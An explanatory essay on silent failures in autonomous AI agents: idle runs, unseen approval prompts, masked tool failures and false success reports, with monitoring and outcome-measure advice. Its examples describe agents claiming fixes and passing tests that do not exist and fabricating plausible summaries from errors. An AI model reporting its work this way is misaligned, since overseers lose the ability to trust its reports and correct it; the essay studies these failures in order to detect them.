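# Silent failures in autonomous agents: idle systems that look healthy and approval prompts nobody sees

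## What a silent failure is

A silent failure is a failure whose signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. Often a log file records the failure correctly, but nobody who could fix it finds out. Engineers who run large computer systems have dealt with such failures for years, and now encounter them in autonomous agents. These agents are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an API (an interface through which one program uses another).

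The definition follows *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), an eight-week study of one agent system in daily use. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for agent-written code that passes its tests but is insecure, and confirmed 170 cases in 1,030 recorded runs. Wu's broader definition is more useful for anyone who leaves an agent unattended.

More people are leaving agents to work unattended, and those agents can do more. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, put the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. They argue that there is no mature way yet to monitor such agents at scale. Fortune (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on the appeal of waking up to find that his agent "has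 done eight hours of work while you slept". The same article describes a user, Yue, whose agent behaved well for weeks in a test inbox but lost her original instruction while working in her real one, and she had to run to her computer. That failure was loud enough for her to catch, whereas a silent failure gives nobody a reason to intervene.

### One agent, four mornings

A small software company might leave an agent to work on its bug reports overnight. A scheduler would start the agent at 11 p.m. each weekday, the same hour as in the sample script in *The Overnight Agent Pattern* (2026), a guide to such set-ups. By 7 a.m. the agent should have fixed what it can and left a summary.

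The language model only produces text. The software around it, the runtime (many engineers say "harness"), schedules the model, enforces permissions and delivers the output. When the model needs to read a file or run a test, it writes a request called a tool call. The runtime carries out the request and feeds the result back as the model's next input. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, this loop repeats until the model stops calling tools and answers, and nothing on disk changes until the runtime runs the tool. The runtime also affects the outcome a good deal. In a test by the software company LangChain, cited in the slides, a model's score on a set of 89 terminal tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5 points after engineers changed only the runtime.

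The company watches a dashboard with two indicators, and both are green four mornings in a row. The health check automatically tests whether the process is running or responding. The heartbeat is a message the process sends regularly to show that it is still running.

On the first morning there is no new code. The agent started on time, and every half hour it reread the bug reports and revised its plan. This is an *empty run*, in which the agent runs but produces nothing. *Why Your AI System Can Look Healthy While Producing Zero Value*, a developers' account of their own agent, describes a real one that lasted three weeks. The agent was up 99.8% of the time, completed more than 500 scans and stored 614 memories about its user, including names, preferences and business context. The service that should have looked up the relevant memories returned "400 Bad Request" throughout, so none of them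 were ever read. The software logged the error and carried on because memory was optional. The developers think a hard dependency, which makes the whole request fail when the lookup fails, would have exposed the fault on the first day. This is one team's report on itself, but the mechanism is simple and plausible.

There is no code on the second morning either, but for a different reason. At 23:40 the agent needed to install a software package, and the runtime displayed an approval prompt in a terminal window in an empty office. An approval prompt is a request for a person's permission before an action runs. The agent spent the night in a *hidden block*, waiting for an answer from someone who did not know about the prompt. Some products now ask for approval less often. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, explains that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code no longer asks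 the user about every command by default. Instead, a classifier judges each action and blocks those that look harmful. This prevents many hidden blocks, but the work can still go unfinished if the classifier stops a necessary step at midnight.

By the third morning, the agent had told the support team that no urgent bugs were open and had spent the night on cosmetic fixes. It had searched the company's bug tracker for reports labeled "urgent", but the tracker uses the label "P1", so the search returned an empty list and a success code. This is a *masked tool failure*, in which an agent acts on the result of a tool call that failed. Li and Guo (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied this situation in commercial APIs, where a query that matches nothing and a query the server doesn't understand can both return HTTP status code 200 and a readable body. The models in their experiments detected the failure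 in 12% of cases. In 41%, they told the user that something did not exist when it did.

On the fourth morning, the summary lists nine bugs as fixed and all tests as passing. But the code repository contains only six fixes, and the last test run took place before the final change. This is a *false success*, a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not.

None of the four nights would have lowered the agent's uptime if uptime were defined as it is for a web server. Whether the same definition should apply to agents is unsettled. The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) found that, as of September 2026, no standards body had published an agreed definition of "AI agent uptime".

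### Gray failure

The standard way to make a large computer system reliable is to detect broken components and restart them or route around them. This works when a component is either working correctly or stopped. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) uses incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to show that components are often in neither state. They drop some of their packets, slow down, or run short of capacity while still responding to the failure detector. The paper attributes most cloud incidents to such failures, but it bases this judgement on the researchers' own operating experience and gives no count.

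Huang and colleagues define gray failure using four terms. A *system* provides a service, and an *app*, which may be a program, a user or an operator, uses it. Inside the system, an *observer* gathers information about whether the system is failing, and a *reactor* acts on what the observer finds. The system is in gray failure when at least one app finds it unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy, a mismatch they call differential observability. The user suffers, but the reactor never starts because the observer has found no fault. In an ordinary crash, both the app and the observer find a fault, and repair begins. If only the observer finds one, repair can begin before any user suffers.

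A simple example is a server whose request handler is stuck while its heartbeat module still works. A detector that relies on heartbeats rates the server as healthy, but clients get no answer. In another case, customers' virtual machines on Azure had severe network trouble, caused for instance by a faulty driver. The manager responsible for detecting faults received each machine's heartbeat through a helper program on the same physical host, so the heartbeat never crossed the broken network. The manager kept recording the machines as healthy until a customer complained.

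The overnight agent fits this model. The company is the app, the two green indicators are the observer, and a script that restarts the agent after a crash would be the reactor. The script would not restart the agent on any of the four nights. During the hidden block, the heartbeat comes from a part of the runtime that keeps working whether or not anyone answers the prompt, much as the Azure heartbeat took a path that avoided the fault.

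Huang and colleagues assume that the app also makes observations, and in the Azure case a customer's complaint revealed the failure. An unattended run lacks the observer who would normally complain, because nobody is watching the agent or ready to answer it. Under their definition, the hidden block at two in the morning becomes a gray failure only when someone at the company arrives, finds no code and starts asking why. Until then it counts as a healthy system, since neither side has noticed a fault.

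Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several signs of health at once, including some that approximate what users experience. For example, test traffic can be sent between servers instead of relying on each server's own status report. This is harder for software built on language models, because the user's experience depends on what a text means. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves such models, says that web monitoring in general measures success separately from whether the task was done correctly, and that engineers have no established convention for monitoring the meaning of the content passing through. The catalogue is deliberately small and has only two entries on silent failures, so it is better evidence for how they happen than for how common they are.

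### Safety, liveness and the need for a deadline

Better indicators would still leave a difficulty that comes from logic. The theory of concurrent programs divides requirements into two kinds. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. ("Safety" here is a technical term, and the bad thing need not be dangerous.)

Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If a run ends, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of sequences that satisfy a requirement.

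- A property is a *safety* property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later undoes it.
- A property is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. It is never too late for the good thing.

They also proved that every property combines one safety property and one liveness property, so the split covers anything the company could require of a run.

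"The agent never changes the live website without approval" is a safety property. If the agent makes an unapproved change at 02:14, the record up to then proves the violation. "The agent eventually fixes the login bug" is a liveness property. If the bug is still unfixed at 02:14, the record doesn't prove a violation, because a fix could still arrive at 02:20 or next week. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that a finite period of observation can always reveal a violation of a safety property but never of a liveness property. The company can, however, confirm that a fix has arrived by testing it.

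Monitoring that checks only for prohibited actions will miss an agent that does nothing, because inaction breaks none of the rules. It would have found no violations on the night of the hidden block, since the agent took no action without permission.

Replacing "eventually" with a deadline allows a requirement to fail visibly. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a requirement for a response within a set period has many characteristics of a safety property, although a requirement for a response at some point is a classic case of liveness. For example, "The agent fixes the login bug by 03:00" is violated if no fix exists at 03:00, and a fix at 03:10 does not reverse the violation. Every alarm for idleness contains a deadline of this sort. The watchdog in *The Overnight Agent Pattern*, a program that monitors the agent from outside, has separate rules for a process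 that exits with an error and for a "stuck agent". Under the second rule, it kills the task and reschedules it after "no progress for N minutes".

Both N and the definition of "progress" need to be chosen carefully. Suppose a fix usually takes forty minutes and a hard one takes two hours. With N at thirty minutes, the watchdog kills healthy work all night, and with N at eight hours, it goes off when the staff are already at their desks. No setting removes this trade-off, because the watchdog can detect only that the agent is late. The agent in the empty run wrote to its log every half hour, so a watchdog that counted log entries as progress, with N at forty-five minutes, would never have fired. The deadline has to apply to the result the company wants, here a fix that passes its tests.

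The empty run and the hidden block are both liveness failures, so both need a deadline. The hidden block is easier to catch because the runtime has a record of the open prompt from 23:40 onwards and can alert someone within minutes, without waiting to infer a problem from the absence of fixes.

In masked tool failures and false successes, by contrast, the agent makes a false statement at a definite moment. This violates the safety property that the agent never reports anything the system's state contradicts. Detecting the violation requires comparing the report with the system's state, but it doesn't require a deadline. Without this comparison, deadlines stop working too, because if the watchdog counts the agent's own report of nine fixes as progress, the false success resets its timer.

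### What a language model adds

In the example from Huang and colleagues, the stuck request handler could not send its clients a message saying that all was well. An agent can send one, and usually someone has told it to report on its work. An agent that fails overnight may therefore also write the morning summary, which will be as well written as the summary of a successful night.

This weakens the last line of defence in the older kind of system, the dissatisfied user. The company finds that code is missing after the empty run or the hidden block, but after the masked tool failure its support team reads that no urgent bugs are open and has no reason to doubt it. The system now looks healthy to both the user and the observer, and may continue to for weeks. Wu calls such output "fail-plausible", meaning fluent but false content that a model produces from an error it was given as input.

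This can happen without any intention to deceive. The model received an empty list, and "no urgent bugs are open" is a fair summary of an empty list. Warning an agent that a result is suspect helps only partly. In the experiments in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received a warning stated lower confidence, and many mentioned the warning in their answers, but by default they still gave a number.

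## Why these failures appear in operation and not in tests

The software company in the example would probably have tested its agent before leaving it alone at night. A developer would have given it old bug reports, watched it fix them, and run automated tests on the runtime. These tests could all have passed and the four bad mornings could still have happened. Wu's June 2026 study gives the most detailed evidence on why this happens. It covers only one system, but for long enough to catch failures that last for weeks.

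### Eight weeks of one agent system

The system is a personal assistant that has run on a single Mac since early March 2026. It connects models from eight providers to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that people use through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, summarize them and send digests to Wu, who owns and operates the system. Wu develops it with Anthropic's model Claude, while other models do the assistant's daily work.

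The system was heavily tested for a one-person project, with 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. A daily audit also ran 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules.

Wu collected all 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June that reached the live system, stayed silent for a time while all automated indicators were green, and ended with a full written analysis. Each analysis had to reconstruct the timeline and identify what triggered the failure, the design flaw that spread it, and what hid it. Some incidents contained several silent failures, for a total of at least 28.

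Wu first sorted the incidents by the job or file that had failed, but this was useless for prevention because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs. The final five classes instead describe how the error escaped notice.

| Class | What goes wrong | Incidents | Silence span |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirks | The code is right, but the live machine behaves differently from the developer's | 1, plus 6 lesser events | hours to weeks |
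| B. Wrong design assumptions | The code relies on a file layout or input format that the live system doesn't have | 4 | days |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | One layer drops an error, or several layers strip out its cause | 5 | hours to days |
| D. Fabrication | A model turns an error in its input into a believable report | 4 | hours to days |
| E. Omissions and blind diagnostics | Nobody carried out a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool fails and its output looks normal | 8 | hours to 60 days |

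Class D is the fail-plausible output described earlier. Class E includes a job that was built but never ran because nobody added it to the schedule.

Wu reports that failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. These limits are rough, since the paper also describes a nine-hour outage and 67 governance checks that passed for months because they executed empty code. A unit test or the next run quickly exposed ordinary coding errors. The faults that lasted for weeks were in deployment, operating system permissions and the monitoring itself, where no test ran. Noticing a silent failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

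One of the class B incidents lasted five days. A function looked for a registry file in three locations, but the deployment process had put the file somewhere else. When the function didn't find the file, it switched to a mode without filtering and wrote a line to the log, which nobody read. A related feature that should have recorded health scores never ran. The unit tests passed throughout because their sample files (a "fixture") had the registry in a location the function checked, unlike the live system.

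In the 60-day incident, a backup to an external disk kept failing with a permission error. Over several weeks, the investigation ruled out six explanations, including the disk's format, file ownership and a loose connection. The operating system's audit log finally showed the cause, which was that macOS by default withholds full disk access from programs started by cron, the scheduler behind the backup. The same restriction had blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the software collecting their results recorded as normal. For example, a tool that lists the programs using a disk returned an empty list because macOS denied it access, and it returns the same empty list when no programs are using the disk. The tools now record a refusal as a separate result.

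Wu calls these 60 days the longest silence in the study, but elsewhere calls them a 60-day investigation. Somebody must have known about the failed backups for part of that time, so they probably went unnoticed for less than 60 days.

### Who noticed the failures

Wu estimates that about 70% of the silent failures were found by a person reading what the system had sent and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. Other faults appeared when code that had worked in development first ran on the live Mac. During the study, Wu began setting aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did.

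Unit tests found almost none of the failures, but the selection of incidents guarantees that result, because a fault that a test caught before release never became an incident. The study therefore cannot measure what share of all faults the tests stopped, which may well have been most of them.

The same caution applies to the first 15 incidents, which Wu audited to see whether the governance checks in place before each one could have caught it. The checks could have fully prevented none and would have given a partial warning of two. A near-zero score was expected, since the checks were already running and the study includes only what got past them. The reason for the misses is more informative. In 12 of the 15 cases, no check had ever covered the kind of thing that went wrong, so applying the existing checks more diligently would not have helped.

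Checks written after an incident did much better. Wu judged that they would fully or largely prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. The scope of the new check mattered. In one case, Wu repaired a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. No fault came back once a scan of the whole codebase covered its type. But new types of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, and each could get through once before anyone had written a check for it.

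It is unclear how far these findings apply to other systems, because Wu studied one system with one owner. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive reader. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, and no independent coders checked their judgement. Claude also helped to write the incident reports and drafted the paper. The study omits failures that were still silent in June, so some may have stayed silent longer than the longest case it records. Anyone can check the counts against the public code repository, but it is harder to check whether the reports identify the right causes.

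The frequencies in this study are therefore a poor guide to other systems. The mechanisms are more credible, because a reader can follow each one and other teams describe similar ones. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of another live OpenClaw deployment, scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, and most of the supposedly autonomous activity depended on a person noticing the failure and restarting the job.

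### Insecure patches behind passing tests

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* has larger numbers, but it counts something different. The researchers gave 150 Python security tasks to each of seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, for a total of 1,050 runs. They analyzed 1,030 after discarding 20 that timed out, crashed or stopped halfway.

A patch counted as a candidate silent failure if it parsed correctly and passed the available functional tests, but failed a security scan or scored high on an estimate of how easily an attacker could exploit it. Reviewers manually confirmed 170 of the 252 candidates, of which 131 were clear cases and 39 were partial defences that an attacker could plausibly still get past.

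In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from a user's input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they contained only harmless inputs.

The 170 cases make up 16.5% of the runs, but this is not a general failure rate, because the researchers chose tasks to find as many kinds of failure as possible and used one small, older model throughout.

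An insecure patch exists as soon as the agent stops, so a better test can find the flaw immediately, but an idle agent leaves nothing to scan. In this study, a run in which the agent waited for permission would most likely have reached the 600-second time limit and been among the 20 discarded. The results are good evidence that a passing test confirms only what it checks, but they don't show how often agents stop working.

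### Tests share the builder's assumptions

The harmless inputs in the shell-command task and the misplaced registry file have the same cause. A test and the code it checks often rest on the same assumptions about the live system, so if an assumption is wrong, both are wrong in the same way and the test passes. In another case from Wu, 12 tests passed on text with a heading style that the live program never produced, while the owner received three message windows instead of four.

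A test could have missed the masked tool failure on the third morning for this reason. A developer who believes that the bug tracker uses the label "urgent" will create test reports with that label. The agent will find them, and the test will pass. The mistake will appear only when the agent runs against the real tracker, which uses the label "P1".

API documentation often lacks the machine-readable rules that test generators need. Li and Guo examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 published API descriptions and found that only 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint that software could check. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared only in the prose. A program that generates tests from such a description cannot generate tests for those rules.

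Language models also make failures harder to reproduce in tests, because their output varies even when the instructions don't. One of Wu's programs identified the title and summary in a model's response by their line numbers. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and users received messages with a separator string as the title. A test that uses a complete, saved response will always pass, while one that calls the real model will pass on most runs, and a developer may dismiss the rare failure as noise.

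### A person at hand and permissions already granted

A developer testing an agent at her desk can remove a block without realizing it. When an approval prompt appears, she presses a key and the agent continues. The test counts as a success, and she may not remember that the agent needed her approval.

Interactive sessions rarely leave the agent alone for long. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. Even the 99.9th percentile was just over 45 minutes in January 2026, nearly double what it was in October. A person who returns to the conversation every minute or so will see a prompt almost as soon as it appears, but the overnight agent works for eight hours with nobody there to see one.

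Automated tests usually avoid approval prompts, since a test that waits for a person cannot run by itself. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark with 328 cases, ran each of its seven agent configurations in the most permissive non-interactive mode available, so that no run would wait for confirmation. Terminal-Bench's *Introduction*, the guide to a benchmark of command-line tasks, shows how to start Claude Code with seven tools allowed in advance, including the shell and file editing. Both choices are sensible for a benchmark, but neither benchmark measures what the company's agent will do at a prompt.

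An agent can also stop for approval on a new server at a command that ran freely on the developer's laptop, because the server lacks the laptop's saved permission rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without asking. Some 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These figures predate the August switch to a classifier as the default on several plans, but they suggest that many developers test with permissions they granted long ago and may have forgotten.

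Wu's development environment was even more permissive. It was a Linux container where programs ran as root, the account with unrestricted rights. The live system was a Mac that restricted scheduled programs, and this restriction, which did not exist in the container where the developer tested, broke the backups.

When an agent moves from testing to unattended operation, it often loses permissions just as the person who could grant them goes home. The company may not see its first real approval prompt until the prompt has gone unanswered all night.

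### How little running time a test suite adds up to

Even a test with realistic permissions and data may end before a fault has time to occur.

Suppose the company has 500 tests that each run the agent for two minutes, a total of 1,000 minutes, or 16.7 hours. If a certain fault arises at random, on average once in 200 operating hours, the expected number of occurrences during the tests is 16.7/200, or about 0.083.

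To find the chance of seeing the fault at least once, divide the total time *T* into *n* short intervals. If the fault occurs at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it occurs in any one interval is about *λT/n*. The chance that it occurs in none of them is (1 − *λT/n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−*λT*) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−*λT*) = 1 − e^(−16.7/200) ≈ 0.08.

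The suite has an 8% chance of exposing the fault. In operation, the agent runs eight hours a night and reaches 200 hours after 25 nights. By then, there is a 63% chance that the fault has occurred. A company that wanted a 95% chance of seeing it in testing would need about 600 hours, or 18,000 two-minute tests.

By the same formula, a fault that occurs on average once every 5.6 hours has a 95% chance of appearing in 16.7 hours of tests. If every test passes, the company can be 95% confident only that the agent has no fault more frequent than this. A fault that occurs about once a night could still be there.

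These figures assume that a minute of testing is as likely to expose a fault as a minute of operation. That overstates the value of the tests, because some faults appear only in long sessions, and no number of short tests will reveal them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such fault. On 26 March, the company released a change that was meant to clear a model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by staff. None of the 18,000 two-minute tests would have included an idle hour. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and said that users' reports had made the fix possible.

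Other faults depend on how much has already happened in a session. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. An overnight run might reach twenty blocks, which a two-minute test seldom will.

Time of day and load can matter too. Wu's evening digest failed on two consecutive days because the main provider was unavailable and the daytime jobs had used up the fallback provider's free quota. The same digest could have worked if tested by itself in the morning. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a decision system that switched to a simpler model whenever heavy traffic threatened its response limit of 100 to 150 milliseconds. Its speed and error rate still looked good while its decisions got worse. Pandey does not identify the system, so outsiders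 cannot verify the account. The paper's criticism of agent benchmarks is easier to check. AgentBench, for example, tests only single sessions, with tools that are always available.

### Faults between components

The failed digest was also hard to diagnose. The provider reported that the quota had run out, but one program wrapped this response in a general server error, the next ignored the body of the message, and a third shortened the error to a code and a phrase. The owner received "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which gave no hint of what to fix. Each program's handling of the error could reasonably have passed a unit test.

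In the 13-hour incident, the agent finished a task and wrote some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary file, but the runtime treated any text in it as a signal to start a special routine. In that routine, the model answered with a short code if nothing needed attention, and another component removed the code from outgoing messages. The user wrote to the agent for 13 hours and got no replies, although every component worked as designed.

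Wu concludes that the longest-lasting failures occurred in the "seams" between simple parts. These seams multiply quickly: forty jobs and eight providers make 320 possible pairs, before counting quotas, file locations or session state. A test suite covers only the combinations somebody thought of. Adding safeguards can make matters worse, because each one is another component with its own seams. A tool Wu built to keep the actual schedule in line with the planned one caused three incidents before Wu restricted what it could change.

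The Claude Code bug also arose where components interact, in this case the software that manages a session's history, the API and the model's reasoning. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff who tried the product did not see what customers saw. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use the exact public version.

The company also ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. With access to all the relevant repositories, the newer Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is one bug, reviewed in hindsight, but it suggests that a capable reviewer may catch some of these faults before release if it can see the code of all the components that interact. Such a reviewer would not have caught the blocked backup, because a macOS default that appeared in none of the code caused it. Finding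 a fault like that before it does harm requires running the agent on the machine where it will work, under the same account and scheduler, and then checking that the backup exists.

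## Choosing measures that show useful work

An outcome measure counts the verified changes that the owner deployed an agent to make, not the agent's activity along the way. For a backup job, one such measure is checking that the backup exists. The software company can find an outcome measure for its overnight agent in four steps.

1. Write down what the agent is for. "Works on bug reports" describes activity, while "customers stop running into the bugs they report" describes a purpose.
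2. Name a change in the world that would show it. Here this is a fix that has reached the main copy of the code and passes the tests.
3. Find a record of that change that the agent doesn't write. The morning summary doesn't qualify, and neither does a "closed" label in the bug tracker if the agent can set it. The server that runs the company's tests keeps its own log of which version passed and when.
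4. Count the entries in that record every night, including the nights with none.

The third step is the hardest, because an agent with broad permissions can write almost anywhere. If it can edit the tests, it can influence whether they pass, so the company should keep some tests where the agent can't change them.

A developer writing for O'Reilly left an agent running experiments on a training script overnight to improve a single score. The agent spent four hours chasing a bug introduced by a linter, a tool that checks and tidies code, and never reported the problem. The developer found out only because the score had stopped improving, which led them to read the logs.

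### From a running process to a served purpose

Measures range from signs that the process is running to signs that it is doing useful work. Those closer to useful work are harder to collect, but they are less likely to miss a silent failure.

| Measure | For the overnight agent | What can be broken while it reads normal |
|---|---|---|
| Process alive | The heartbeat arrives on time | The agent is waiting at a prompt nobody sees |
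| Activity | Tool calls, log entries, responses | The agent rereads the same reports or repeats a failing call |
| Steps completed | Sessions end with "ok" and patches exist | A session ended politely after an error, or nobody merged the patches |
| State changed | Fixes reach the main code and pass the tests | The fixes are trivial, or they feed a feature that doesn't work |
| Purpose served | Customers stop reporting the bugs | Customers have given up reporting, or someone else removed the cause |

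*When Your AI Agents Look Busy But Are Actually Broken* (Jeff, 2026) is an operator's unaudited account of six agents whose dashboard showed "Working" and whose scheduled jobs showed "ok". The session logs showed that one agent had produced nothing useful in all nine sessions, because its model returned an empty response after the first error. Another agent's model wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the runtime neither ran them nor recorded an error.

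Jeff then built a health score, the share of an agent's last 20 sessions that contained no errors. This is better than a heartbeat, but an idle agent can still score well. A third agent's model made no tool calls in half of its sessions, and a session without tool calls can't produce tool errors. Jeff also checked whether each session changed any files, which catches these idle sessions.

The three-week run in *Why Your AI System Can Look Healthy While Producing Zero Value* passed more of these checks before it failed. Its uptime and scan count looked good, and the software completed its steps: it extracted facts about the user, removed duplicates, scored each fact's priority and saved snapshots on schedule. The state also changed, since the database gained 614 memories.

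The software was meant to use those memories in its answers. To find the relevant ones, it had to turn the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning, and look for memories with similar embeddings. The service that computes embeddings failed, so no search began. Another component detected that the agent was repeating itself and lowered the priority of some memories, but this had no effect because nothing read the priorities either.

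The database counted how often the software had used each memory, and all 614 counts were zero. The developers had a good outcome measure from the first day. Checking the counts after one question from the user would have exposed the fault. Nobody has audited the developers' account, but the error they describe would have kept every count at zero.

The company should keep the lower measures because they help locate a fault. If fixes stop arriving, the heartbeat shows whether the process has died. It also shouldn't rely only on customers, who may take weeks to notice that a bug has gone. Verified fixes are a reasonable basis for a nightly alarm, and customers' reports can show over a longer period whether the fixes matter.

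### A monitor that logged the same warning 180 times

A monitor can run without doing useful work. Renze's *AI Agent Silent Failures* describes a health check that looked for a chat service's processes every two minutes. On 21 March it found none for six hours, logged "No AgentChat processes found" 180 times and notified nobody. During that time, 47 messages got delayed responses, and one user restarted their own software, thinking the problem was on their end.

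Renze's account is also unaudited, and it is written in the agent's voice, so it is hard to tell what a person did from what the software did. But its arithmetic is consistent, since 180 checks at two-minute intervals take six hours.

The monitor performed perfectly by a measure of activity. It made the right comparison, zero processes against an expected minimum of one, but only logged the result as a warning. An outcome measure is of little use unless a set value triggers an alert to someone. Renze changed the rule so that zero processes would alert a person, then stopped the service to test the alert, which failed to arrive the first time.

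Counting processes is still a weak measure. If the chat service had been running but unable to answer, the monitor would have found one process and reported no problem. Comparing the number of messages received with the number answered would catch both faults.

### Comparing expected runs with observed runs

Renze's monitor left a log, but one incident that Wu (2026) reports in *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* left none. Wu and Claude had built a daily analysis job, tested it, added it to the registry of jobs and deployed it. The last step was to add a line to the machine's schedule, but nobody remembered to do it. The job missed two runs due at 22:30, and the user noticed 48 hours later.

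Two safeguards could have caught the omission, but each had a bug. A check before deployment searched for only one of two possible warning messages. The tool that installs schedule lines didn't check whether the installation had worked, so it could display a green tick for a line the system had rejected.

A job that has never run has no errors, slow responses or failed steps, so no measure calculated from its logs can reveal the failure. Operators can detect it by comparing the number of actual runs with the number expected. The expected number has to come from a list kept outside the scheduler, because the scheduler has no record of a job it never received.

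Wu's daily audit now compares what is declared with what is observed. One printed report shows 36 jobs declared in the registry and 36 observed in the machine's schedule. It also lists seven declared model providers, but only two were available because the others lacked access keys. Of the 14 declared document sources, three were missing from the search index.

A line in the schedule doesn't prove that the job ran, so the company should also count completed runs. Some schedulers make this easy. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, the documentation for one agent scheduler, each job's record includes its schedule, the time of its last run and the number of runs completed. An agent scheduled for 11 p.m. every weekday should complete five runs a week.

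The comparison should test for equality, because too many runs are also a fault. The tool that installed Wu's schedule lines tested only whether one count was less than another, and in a separate incident the system kept creating a duplicate schedule line. The sample record in the Nous Research documentation would also fail this test. It describes a daily job created on 1 January 2025 and last run on 15 January, with 42 completed runs where the schedule allows 15. The values are presumably invented for illustration, but in a live system they would be worth investigating.

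### Targets that reward idleness or motion

A useful indicator can be a poor target. Suppose the company also asks its agent to mark urgent bug reports, and 3% of reports are urgent. An agent that never marks any would be 97% accurate.

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes a collapse of this kind. In the study, several agents wrote and revised the instructions that a model, Llama 3.1 70B, used to decide whether a doctor's note mentioned a symptom. The agents revised the instructions using 200 notes, and the researchers tested each of seven versions on another 200. The rarest symptom, Long COVID "brain fog", appeared in 3% of notes, or about six of the 200 test notes.

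In the third and sixth versions, the system found none of these cases, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%. A detector that flags nothing would miss the six real cases and get the other 194 notes right, which is 97%. An accuracy of 95% means ten errors, so at that level the system missed all six cases and wrongly flagged about four other notes, which is worse than flagging nothing.

The system had separate targets for sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) and specificity (the share of other notes it correctly leaves alone), and it swung back and forth as it adjusted to improve one and then the other. Accuracy wasn't a target, so pursuing it didn't cause the collapse. The researchers' plain-language summary, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), suggests that the system learned to raise its scores by becoming more conservative,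 but the paper supports only the weaker claim that the accuracy score hid the collapse. The danger of using accuracy as a target follows from the arithmetic alone.

Sensitivity on its own is no better. The researchers compared their system with a list of relevant words drawn up by experts, which flagged every note. It found every case, and its accuracy would have been about 3%. A common compromise is the F1 score,

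F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of real cases found, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of cases missed. A detector that never fires scores 0. One that flags all 200 notes scores 12/(12 + 194), or about 0.06, which matches the published result for the word list.

Even a sound score becomes unreliable when an agent can work towards it directly. Cagan and colleagues added another agent to steer the revisions whenever improvement stalled. For brain fog, the best F1 rose to 0.47 on the notes used for revision but was 0 on the notes held back for testing. Each set had only about six real cases, so any result is arguably fragile, but the gap is still a good reason for the company to keep some of its checks out of the agent's reach.

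An agent can meet other targets just by staying busy. In *My AI agent answered 488 times a session. It shipped nothing*, Yurukusa worried that a coding agent would sit idle and built a watchdog that prompted it whenever it had been quiet for three minutes. Over about 32 days and 295 sessions, the agent gave a median of 488 responses per session, and only six sessions had no responses. Meanwhile, 36 finished drafts remained unpublished, and a newly started ledger of outcomes recorded no sales.

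Yurukusa sells a book about the method, and nobody has audited the numbers. They also don't quite match the post's title, because the post lists ¥6,144 of cumulative revenue without reconciling it with the empty ledger. If publishing a draft required Yurukusa's decision, Yurukusa was responsible for part of the delay. Still, the count of responses could not have revealed any of this, because it would have been just as high if every draft had sold. An earlier version of the agent used in the three-week run had scheduled its own jobs and repeated stored responses 121 times in one day. Its developers fixed that, and the next version worked correctly but had no effect.

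A target for low error rates has a similar weakness, because the easiest way to meet it is to stop recording errors. In *r2 six months of change*, Tunguz describes an agent whose error rate read zero for six weeks, then rose to 15% and later 34%. Tunguz says the rate rose because the software began reporting failures it had previously left out, not because the agent got worse. Those failures included 21 stranded threads, the oldest 18 days old.

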